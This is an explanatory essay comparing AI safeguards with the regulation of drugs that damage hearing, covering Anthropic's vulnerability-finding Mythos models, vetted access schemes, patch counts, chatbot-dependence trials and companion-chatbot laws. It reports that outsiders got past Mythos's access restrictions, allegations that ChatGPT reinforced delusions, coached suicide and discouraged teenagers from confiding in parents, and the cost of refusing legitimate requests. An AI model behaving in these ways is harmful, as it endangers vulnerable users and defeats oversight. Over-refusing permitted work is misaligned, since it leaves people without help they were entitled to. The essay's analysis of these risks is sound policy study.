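The EU's rule on sexual deepfakes gives the person in the picture a veto of this kind. This is workable because anyone making the image knows who that person is. The future victims of a cyberattack are unknown, so nobody can ask for their consent. Compensation suits them better, though a victim could rarely prove which AI model the attacker had used. A fund that all developers pay into would remove the need for that proof.

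### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

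Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

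Two weeks after Mythos launched, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised people had got past the model's access restrictions through a contractor's systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On 2 June, the day of a US executive order on AI security, it announced that about 150 more organisations would get access. A week later it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards for general release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as part of a shift by the leading developers towards selective access.

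On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, DW reported. Anthropic blocked everyone to be sure of complying, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos back first, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. So for several days an American power company could use Mythos to check its software while a German company running the same software could not.

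By November the arrangement had settled into two products, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying system. Anybody can use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. A drug company can't split thalidomide this way, because no version of it both treats myeloma and is harmless to a fetus. If Fable's safeguards hold, most users lose little and outsiders are protected. Much therefore depends on how hard the safeguards are to get around.

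### How the vetting works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three levels of access that the company introduced in October.

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
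| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, each reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

An individual applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its registration number, and for the upper two levels it must confirm that it runs background checks on staff. A company that tests other people's systems needs proof of its standing, such as an accreditation. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data at every level. It normally records what approved users do so it can look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

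OpenAI has run a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since earlier in 2026. In April it was letting in more people than Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), and users who passed stricter checks got more powerful tools. OpenAI introduced its strongest security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

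The fears have a basis in GPT-6 Cyber's test results. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. It also found 81 serious new flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, which the company soon began to fix. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity abilities as "Critical", a level above "High".

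Both companies screen applicants for identity and occupation, which favours established firms. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that big companies depend on open-source projects that have no security budget. Anthropic partly meets this objection by letting individual maintainers apply for Defense Access, and it aims to reply within two days. These maintainers cannot apply for the higher levels, even though an attacker may be writing exploits against their code.

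### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

Outsiders gain from Mythos only if somebody repairs the flaws it finds. Anthropic publishes a running count of reports and repairs for open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
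| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, but about seven out of eight reported flaws still had no known repair in November. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Even a published repair protects only the people who install it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the two counts use different definitions. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of benefit. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain the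 paper's harsh tone but does not make its figures wrong.

Neither number includes what the partners did with their own software. By May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. Companies that control their own code can repair it quickly, so the total benefit may be much larger than the open-source figures suggest, though most of it is not publicly visible. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold them, since attackers could exploit a published flaw that nobody has repaired, but doing so also prevents anyone else from checking the benefit.

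VulnCheck identified 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and knew of attackers using two of them. It treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low figure fits that view, but it could also mean that defenders repaired the worst flaws first or that attackers had not yet learned of them. It does not cover attacks that approved users might carry out with the model, which vetting is supposed to prevent. An evaluator of a thalidomide programme would first ask how much of the harm the programme was meant to prevent had still occurred.

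Some of the burden has fallen on the maintainers. By November Anthropic had sent them 3,225 reports without outside review, in some cases because they had asked for everything. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, had received 45 reports and examined 34. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Outside firms, however, judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be genuine. Both results can be correct, because the firms reviewed only about a sixth of the findings and count a flaw as genuine even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

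In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that its own capacity to check findings is also a bottleneck. Anthropic responded by letting projects choose whether to have their code scanned for free. Volunteers therefore have something like a patient's right to refuse treatment, though refusing does not remove the flaws from their code.

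In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models available in mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious software vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. They often blocked one route and left others open, or wrote a repair that passed the tests but missed the underlying fault. Newer models may do better. Six hard cases are also weak evidence about routine ones, and Anthropic reported that customers had used an earlier Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code within three weeks.

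If attackers get comparable models, people whose software is unpatched are worse off until repairs catch up. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations which concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. A large bank will probably patch within days, but a small hospital may take months, and its patients had no part in the decision.

### Thalidomide or cisplatin

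Cisplatin is the better comparison for a companion chatbot because the user bears most of the risk and receives any benefit. The comparison also fits many cases where a model confidently states something false, such as when someone asks about their own tax return. It fits less well when a lawyer relies on a false answer, because the client suffers the harm.

Thalidomide is a much closer comparison for models that find vulnerabilities. Both meet a real need, both endanger people who don't use them, and both are supplied only to those who meet certain conditions. The FDA's 1998 approval of thalidomide is a fair precedent for releasing Mythos to vetted organisations, but not for releasing it to everyone, because the FDA would never have allowed the drug on open sale.

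The thalidomide programme was easier to run than a scheme for screening applicants for a cyber model would be. Hardly any patient wants to harm her own child, so the tests and counselling help her do what she already intends, and a pregnancy test detects the condition that makes the drug dangerous. An attacker who applies for a cyber model will lie, and a passport proves only who they are, not what they plan to do. Opioid painkillers are a closer comparison, because some patients obtain them in order to sell them.

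One patient's thalidomide can harm only a few people, while one approved account might be enough to attack thousands of organisations. A failure rate of 3 per 1,000, roughly what Shin and colleagues found for isotretinoin, would be alarming for such accounts.

Thalidomide also had a single American manufacturer at first, so a patient whom the programme refused had no other legal source. Anthropic expects many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. Once one of them sells such a model without restriction or publishes its weights, the other companies' vetting will stop very few attackers. Restricted access allows time to repair flaws, so the slow rate of repair is more worrying than the number found.

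Neither drug is a good analogy for sexual deepfakes. No method of vetting users would make a nudification app safe, because its intended use is harmful.

### Harms that strike everyone at once

Cisplatin deafening one patient does not make it more likely to deafen the next, and the same is true of unrelated pregnancies exposed to thalidomide. Some harms from AI would not be independent in this way.

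Two hypothetical products each affect a million people. The first gives each person an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm each year. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of harming all million people at once. The expected number of victims is 100 a year for both, so both get the same result under the treatment rule.

In practice the two products are very different. The first will harm close to 100 people every year, usually between 80 and 120. Doctors or regulators would notice, measure the rate and decide whether to accept it, and the 999,900 unharmed people could easily compensate those who were harmed. The second has a 99.9% chance of harming no one over ten years, and its maker could present that record as proof of safety. If the disaster came, no unharmed group would be left to pay for it, and no one could use the first cases as a warning to protect the rest.

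Shared software makes this kind of harm possible. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security code used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but if a criminal had found it first, everyone who relied on that code would have been exposed at the same time, however careful they were.

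The nearest medical equivalent to a flaw shared across AI systems is antibiotic resistance, which can harm people who have never taken the drug that caused it. Doctors manage resistance by following national guidance, which sometimes denies a patient the safest drug. If they weighed the risks one patient at a time, one more dose of cefotaxime would always look harmless. But resistance usually builds up over years, so laboratories can track it and doctors can change drugs before the old ones fail completely, whereas an attack through a shared AI flaw could be over before anyone had rewritten the guidance.

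## Dose limits and protective measures

An oncologist who decides to prescribe cisplatin still has to choose the dose, how often to give it, and whether to add anything that protects the ear. Doctors face the same choices with aminoglycosides and furosemide, but each drug needs a different kind of limit because the injury builds up differently with each.

### Total dose, spacing and speed

Oncologists measure cisplatin in milligrams per square metre (mg/m²) of body surface, so a large patient gets more than a small one. A course for testicular cancer usually totals 300 or 400 mg/m² over three or four cycles. The total matters because cisplatin stays in the cochlea indefinitely, and each cycle adds to what is already there.

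Sanchez, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cisplatin dose, renal function, and other factors on audiometrically-assessed ototoxicity*, tested the hearing of 1,422 survivors of testicular cancer at eight centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. In their statistical model, each additional 100 mg/m² of cisplatin was associated with a rise of 8.7 decibels in the hearing threshold, the level of the quietest high-pitched sounds the men could hear. This may overstate the effect on a typical patient, since the median threshold was 20 decibels in men who had received less than 400 mg/m² and 25 in the rest. *Predicting Hearing Loss in Testicular Cancer Patients after Cisplatin-Based Chemotherapy* also cites an earlier estimate of 3.2 decibels per 100 mg/m².

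Extra cisplatin also did more damage to hearing in men whose kidneys worked poorly. Cisplatin harms the kidneys, so an early cycle may make a later one more dangerous. This is hard to prove from the study because it measured kidney function a median of four years after treatment.

No total dose of cisplatin is safe, and even among the men on lower doses, 72% had tinnitus or hearing loss, compared with 77% of those on higher doses. *Pharmacogenomics of cisplatin‐induced neurotoxicities* found tinnitus about as common at 400 mg/m² as at 300, but 3.1 times as likely above 400, which is a good reason not to exceed 400. However, *Ototoxic effects of antineoplastic drugs* describes a small study in which the patient with the highest total dose, 690 mg/m², had normal hearing.

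The size of each dose seems to matter too. In *Genetic Variants as Predictive Markers for Ototoxicity and Nephrotoxicity*, some patients with head and neck cancer received 100 mg/m² of cisplatin three times and others received 40 mg/m² every week for six or seven weeks. The totals were similar, but nine of the 11 patients with the worst hearing loss had received the larger doses. Limiting cisplatin therefore makes hearing loss less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it can conflict with treating the cancer. Stopping at three cycles to protect his hearing does a man little good if he needs four to be cured.

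Doctors limit the length of aminoglycoside courses and space out the doses. Bacteria die faster when the drug's peak concentration is high, but hair cells in the ear can absorb it only at a limited rate. One large dose followed by a long gap should therefore work as well as several small ones and leave less drug in the ear. Many hospitals now give children a whole day's dose at once, and premature babies may go 36 to 48 hours between doses. Illamola and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials in children in which this schedule cut kidney damage by about two thirds. Hearing damage fell by a third, but that drop could have been due to chance.

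Hospitals also measure the drug in the blood, at its peak and just before the next dose. A low reading before the next dose suggests that the kidneys are clearing the drug, but it is little help in judging harm to the ear. In one study that Illamola and colleagues describe, these readings predicted hearing loss slightly worse than chance. Total exposure and length of treatment predicted it best, so a patient treated for too long can go deaf even if every blood level stays within range.

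For furosemide, the rate of injection matters most, because the drug's usually temporary effect on hearing depends on how much is in the blood at the time. The US label for the injected drug limits high doses to 4 milligrams a minute. The ten patients with kidney failure who went deaf for 90 minutes had received 2,000 milligrams at about 17 times that rate. At the labelled rate, that dose would have taken more than eight hours.

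### Why a diuretic and an aminoglycoside are worse together

The capillaries of the inner ear have tightly joined walls that keep out much of what is in the blood. Furosemide, a loop diuretic, disrupts this barrier, so an aminoglycoside given at about the same time gets through more easily. In animals, loop diuretics raised the amount of aminoglycoside in the cochlea two- to threefold. The diuretic's effect soon passes, but the aminoglycoside can stay in the hair cells for months. Furosemide seldom causes lasting deafness by itself, but it can help an aminoglycoside cause it even if the doctor keeps each drug within its own dose limit.

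The main precaution is to avoid giving aminoglycosides and loop diuretics together. That is difficult in newborn intensive care, where a premature baby may need an antibiotic for suspected sepsis and a diuretic for excess fluid in the same week. Noise may add to the danger, though the evidence for this comes mainly from animals. Sound opens the channels through which aminoglycosides enter hair cells, and neonatal units are typically several times louder than recommended.

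### The PALOH trial

Lowering the dose does not protect a baby with the m.1555A>G variant, because a single dose can cause deafness. Staff have to detect the variant before the first injection and use another antibiotic. Laboratory tests were too slow to give a result in time.

*Rapid Point-of-Care Genotyping to Avoid Aminoglycoside-Induced Ototoxicity in Neonatal Intensive Care* (McDermott, Mahaveer and colleagues, 2022) describes the PALOH trial of a 26-minute bedside genetic test in two English hospitals. The trial enrolled 751 babies in 2020, and nurses swabbed their cheeks on admission. Of the 526 who received antibiotics, 424 had a usable result. The test correctly identified three carriers, who all got cefotaxime instead of gentamicin. It did not delay treatment, as babies waited an average of 55 minutes for antibiotics during the trial and 56 minutes before it.

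The test made no errors in the laboratory but performed worse on the wards. There, 17% of tests failed to give a result, and five babies wrongly tested positive, compared with three who were real carriers. The researchers found that the false positives came from cartridges that were not fully inserted into the machine, so they redesigned the cartridges. After further changes, the failure rate fell to 5.7% when staff retested the failed samples in a clinical setting. The test detected all three carriers, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 29%.

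A false alarm did little harm here because the other antibiotic works equally well. The test is also fairly cheap, with NICE putting its full cost at £130.08, or about £65,000 for each carrier found if one baby in 500 has the variant. Illamola and colleagues cite American estimates that such a hearing loss costs more than $1 million over a lifetime, so testing could pay for itself even if most carriers would have kept their hearing anyway.

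### Sodium thiosulfate

Cisplatin damages the hearing of so many patients that doctors cannot screen out everyone at risk. Sodium thiosulfate, an antioxidant, offers children some protection. It binds to cisplatin and removes reactive oxygen species, but *Prevention of cisplatin-induced hearing loss in children* (Meijer, Diepstraten and colleagues, 2024) reports that it does this in the tumour as well as in the ear. Doctors therefore wait six hours after each cisplatin infusion before giving it, by which time the cisplatin should have finished killing cancer cells.

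Reynolds's *Sodium Thiosulfate Prevents Cisplatin-Induced Hearing Loss in Some Children* reports two trials that randomly assigned children to receive cisplatin with or without the antidote, thiosulfate. In SIOPEL 6, which enrolled children with a liver cancer that had not spread, 33% of those given thiosulfate lost hearing, compared with 63% of the others. After three years, 98% of the thiosulfate group and 92% of the others were alive. In ACCL0431, which enrolled children with many kinds of cancer, 29% of those given thiosulfate lost hearing, compared with 56% of the others, and there was no overall difference in survival. Among children whose cancer had spread, however, fewer of those given thiosulfate survived.

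The researchers had not planned to analyse those children separately, and dividing a trial of 104 patients into small groups afterwards is likely to produce some differences by chance. *Cisplatin-Induced Hearing Loss, Oxidative Stress, and Antioxidants as a Therapeutic Strategy* nevertheless treats the result as showing that thiosulfate interferes with cisplatin. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, although the chemistry makes it plausible. SIOPEL 6 cannot settle the question because it excluded children whose cancer had spread.

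Even a small increase in deaths would change whether thiosulfate is worth giving. ACCL0431 suggests that the drug spares about 27 children in 100 from hearing loss. If it also caused five deaths per 100 children, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be worth giving only to a family who thought hearing loss at least 5/27, or 19%, as bad as death, and few would. Winstead explains in *Sodium Thiosulfate Approved to Reduce Chemo-Related Hearing Loss in Children with Cancer* that the FDA approved it only for children whose tumours have not spread. The agency's figures for ACCL0431 also show a smaller benefit, with hearing loss in 44% of children given thiosulfate and 58% of the others.

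A safeguard can make a treatment more or less effective. Edward Neuwelt, who helped lead both trials, told Reynolds that parents of children with medulloblastoma, a brain tumour, often stop their children's cisplatin early because of hearing loss. He hoped to test whether more of these children would survive if thiosulfate let them finish the course.

### Whether more chatbot use does more harm

A daily time limit on a chatbot resembles a limit on cisplatin only if the harm grows with use. In the best-known study of this question, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

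After adjusting for starting levels, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), depended on the chatbot more emotionally (0.10) and used it more compulsively (0.04). This looks like a dose-response relation, in which a larger dose produces a larger effect, but the participants chose their own dose. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

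*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the researchers' preregistered questions, which concern voice and topic rather than time. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, but without a group that used no chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT affected the change.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set the dose themselves, varying an AI model's warmth rather than the time people spent with it. They adjusted the internal activity of an open-weights model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, simulated emotion and sought friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

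Warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Over the month people enjoyed the warm versions less and missed them more. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. Talking about personal matters instead of politics had an effect of the same size. The two together produced one extra case for every 11 people, about what adding the two effects would give. Warmth and personal topics therefore do not seem to amplify each other as furosemide and gentamicin do.

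Attachment peaked at moderate warmth (0.5 on the researchers' scale, where 1 is the warmest setting) and was lower in the warmest version, which people found off-putting. Toning down an extremely gushing chatbot might therefore make its users more attached. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, so making a typical chatbot cooler should reduce attachment. After a month, people's emotional and social health was no better or worse with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

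In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect, and the two-week group saw other people in person more. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some of those who gave it up asked friends or colleagues for help instead.

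People who had held an AI account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. This pattern is closer to cisplatin, whose risk to hearing depends on the cumulative dose, than to furosemide, whose risk depends on how fast it is given. However, the researchers could not assign people to be long-standing users, and early adopters may differ in other ways. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

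Companion bots may do more harm or more good than general assistants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and they had chosen to use the site rather than being assigned to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which companion bots relieved loneliness for up to a week, sometimes about as well as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, texting a bot every day helped less than texting a fellow participant.

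None of these trials assigned people to different amounts of daily use, so the case for a time limit is based on correlation. A better experiment would assign volunteers to 10, 30 or 90 minutes a day. Even that would not measure many of the harms people worry about, because researchers recruit ordinary adults and cannot ethically test how a chatbot affects a suicidal teenager.

### The state lawsuits of October 2026

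On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their claims that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT coaches people to commit suicide, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits are under way. The courts have yet to test these allegations.

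*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT for teenagers has extra safeguards, that it reminds people to take breaks, and that teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average. The last point amounts to saying that the dose is low, but a low average can include a few teenagers who talk to the chatbot for much of the night. In the MIT study, most participants used ChatGPT briefly, while one averaged 28 minutes a day.

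The complaints also combine two kinds of harm. Delusions probably deepen over many conversations, so shorter sessions might help. Bad medical advice or instructions for suicide can cause harm in a single reply, which a teenager can receive in the first five of those 15 minutes.

### Break reminders and age checks

California was one of the first states to legislate. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires a chatbot to remind children at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Three hours is more than six times the daily average of the heaviest user in the MIT study, and it is hard to see what evidence supports that interval. A child can also dismiss the reminder and carry on, whereas a patient cannot prescribe another cycle of cisplatin.

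In September 2026 California replaced that rule with Adam's Law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. New York followed in October. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by the start of September, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), but nine of those laws take effect only in 2027.

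| Law | Main duties start | Limits for under-18s | Whom the company must treat as a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours; measures against sexually explicit content | Users it knows are children |
| California, Adam's Law | July 2027 | Time limits; no lasting memory of conversations by default | Everyone, unless it determines each user's age |
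| New York, S9051B | January 2027 | Twelve kinds of feature, including simulated emotion and flattery | Everyone not yet shown to be an adult |

The details of Adam's Law come from Lecher and from Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*. The details of the New York law come from LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and from Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*.

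The evidence is stronger for New York's approach than for California's memory rule, because New York restricts the warmth that Kirk and colleagues found to increase attachment. In the same trial, giving the model a memory of earlier chats had little effect on attachment, although it made people see the model as slightly more of a friend. The participants were adults, and children may respond differently.

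Age checks, like the PALOH test, are meant to identify people at special risk before they are exposed, but they are less precise. The PALOH test looks for the genetic variant that makes gentamicin dangerous, while age is only a rough guide to who will be harmed. Many 16-year-olds use ChatGPT for homework without trouble, and a 40-year-old man with delusions would pass an age check. A mental health crisis can also begin after a person has started using ChatGPT, whereas a genetic variant is already present before treatment.

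Children can also lie about their age, so California's proposed regulations, as Eichen and Leong explain, would not accept a user's own statement as proof. They would accept a facial age estimate or a government identity document. PALOH suggests that such checks may work less well in homes and schools than in a laboratory. Screening also requires a good alternative for the people it identifies. Babies with the variant get an equally good antibiotic, and children who fail an age check similarly need a safer chatbot that is still useful, or they will probably look for one with no checks.

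### When one answer is enough

If one answer in 10,000 about medicines is dangerously wrong, someone who asks ten such questions a day has about a 31% chance of receiving at least one dangerous answer over a year. A limit of five questions a day lowers the chance to 17%, but it also halves the number of good answers and leaves the balance between benefit and harm in each answer unchanged.

A dose limit improves the balance of benefit and harm only if later doses do more harm than earlier ones or bring less benefit. This seems to hold for cisplatin beyond 400 mg/m², where tinnitus becomes much more common. It may also hold for a lonely person's fourth hour with a companion bot. There is no reason to expect it to hold for factual errors, since the hundredth answer is no more likely to be false than the first unless long conversations make the model less accurate.

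Limits do even less to prevent sexual deepfakes, because an app that allows ten images a day can still be used against ten people a day. A quota also cannot make a model that finds software vulnerabilities safe, because one working exploit may be enough and a determined attacker can open several accounts. The quota would, however, slow down someone trying to attack thousands of targets.

Doctors avoid giving gentamicin to carriers of the m.1555A>G variant, rather than lowering the dose. The equivalents for AI are to block the harmful output or to keep the model from people who would misuse it.

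### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

A safeguard that blocks harmful requests can interfere with a model's useful work, just as thiosulfate can interfere with chemotherapy in a tumour. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, then out of a million requests the filter stops 99 malicious ones and refuses 9,999 honest ones, or about 100 honest requests for every malicious one it stops. PALOH had fewer than two false alarms for each carrier, and they did almost no harm. Whether 100 refusals are too many depends on what the attackers would have done and what the honest users lose.

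Some safeguards barely reduce a system's usefulness, such as an image generator's refusal to undress people. Declining to guess also seems to reduce it little, since the more cautious model in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison gave almost as many right answers as the other. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, so a company could probably make its chatbot less affectionate without making it less helpful. Some lonely adults would still miss the warmth, and under New York's law they will have to prove their age to keep it.

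Refusals do more harm in mental health and security. A chatbot that ends every conversation mentioning suicide cannot help someone plan it, but it also turns away a person who wants to talk and a mother trying to understand her son. A security tester may need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious, and the request can look identical to an attacker's. Safeguards can block the tester's work, much as the protective drug thiosulfate may undo treatment in children whose cancer has spread. The FDA left those children out of its approval of thiosulfate, and Anthropic makes a similar exception when it gives vetted testers a model with fewer safeguards.

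## Monitoring for damage

Neither the dose of an ototoxic drug nor its level in the blood reliably predicts who will lose hearing. *Audiologic Management of Individuals Receiving Cochleotoxic Drug Therapy*, a guideline the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association adopted in 1993, therefore calls for hearing tests throughout treatment, so that doctors learn of damage before the patient notices it. Researchers still judge hospitals against this guideline, and the review *From Ototoxicity to Otoprotection* recommends it for countries without their own.

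### The hearing tests step by step

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) recommends that audiologists work with the hospital pharmacy to list patients on ototoxic drugs, so that they know whom to test.

Each patient then takes a baseline hearing test. For cisplatin, the test should take place in the week before the first dose, and no later than 24 hours after it, because a single course can do measurable damage. For aminoglycosides, the limit is 72 hours after the first dose, based on animal experiments with kanamycin. The audiologist tests pitches from 250 to 8,000 hertz, and ideally up to 20,000, then repeats part of the test to check whether the patient's answers are consistent.

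The audiologist tests the patient's hearing again in the 24 hours before each course of cisplatin, or every week during treatment with an aminoglycoside. More tests follow right after treatment and three and six months later, because hearing can begin to fail after the last dose. Very ill patients may manage only a few minutes of testing, so the audiologist starts with the highest pitches, where damage usually appears first, and works down.

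Three results count as a change from the baseline:

- a loss of 20 decibels at any one pitch
- a loss of 10 decibels at two neighbouring pitches
- no response at three neighbouring pitches that the patient could hear before

The second rule sets a lower threshold for hearing loss because random errors tend to affect isolated pitches, so a shift at two neighbouring pitches is more likely to be real. The audiologist also checks the middle ear, because an infection there can muffle sound even if the drug has done no damage.

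A change in hearing counts only if a second test within 24 hours confirms it. Suppose chance produces a false change in 5% of tests. Over six tests without retesting, just over a quarter of patients with undamaged ears (1 − 0.95⁶) would have at least one false alarm. If a second, independent test has to agree, the rate per test falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and only about 1.5% of those patients would have a false alarm over the whole course. ASHA still set its limits low on purpose, because it preferred an occasional false alarm to a late warning.

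The audiologist tells the prescribing doctor about a confirmed change in hearing as soon as possible. The doctor then decides whether to lower the dose, switch drugs or continue the current treatment.

The evidence for these rules is weaker than their precision suggests. ASHA itself calls the criteria for a change in hearing controversial. The detailed protocol in the appendix to its guideline relies on five studies led by Stephen Fausti, who also chaired the committee that wrote the guideline. Hospitals also differ on when to retest. The Italian centre described in *Practice of Monitoring Cisplatin-Induced Ototoxicity by Audiology, ENT, and Oncology Specialists* retests patients at the end of each cycle rather than immediately before the next one.

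Gentamicin harms balance more than hearing, but ASHA recommends no routine balance test because its committee found none that suited sick patients. Waiting for patients to complain of dizziness is a poor substitute for testing. *Cisplatin-Induced Ototoxicity in Head and Neck Cancer*, a systematic review, describes 45 patients whose balance reflexes had weakened six weeks after cisplatin and radiation. They felt no dizziness, and ordinary hearing tests showed no significant change.

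### What monitoring can prevent

Hearing damage from cisplatin or an aminoglycoside is permanent by the time a test detects it, so testing can only help prevent further loss. Testing helps most when the loss is still confined to the highest pitches, because a change of treatment may then save the lower pitches the patient needs to understand speech. It saves no hearing if the doctor has no acceptable alternative or doesn't look at the result.

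Monitoring can still help the patient live with hearing loss. A child who cannot hear consonants may need hearing aids before falling behind at school. This benefit also depends on follow-up care. *Identifying Gaps and Opportunities to Improve Ototoxicity Management in Veterans With Cancer* (Lacey, Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 39 of 156 cancer patients who were prescribed a hearing aid at a St Louis hospital obtained one.

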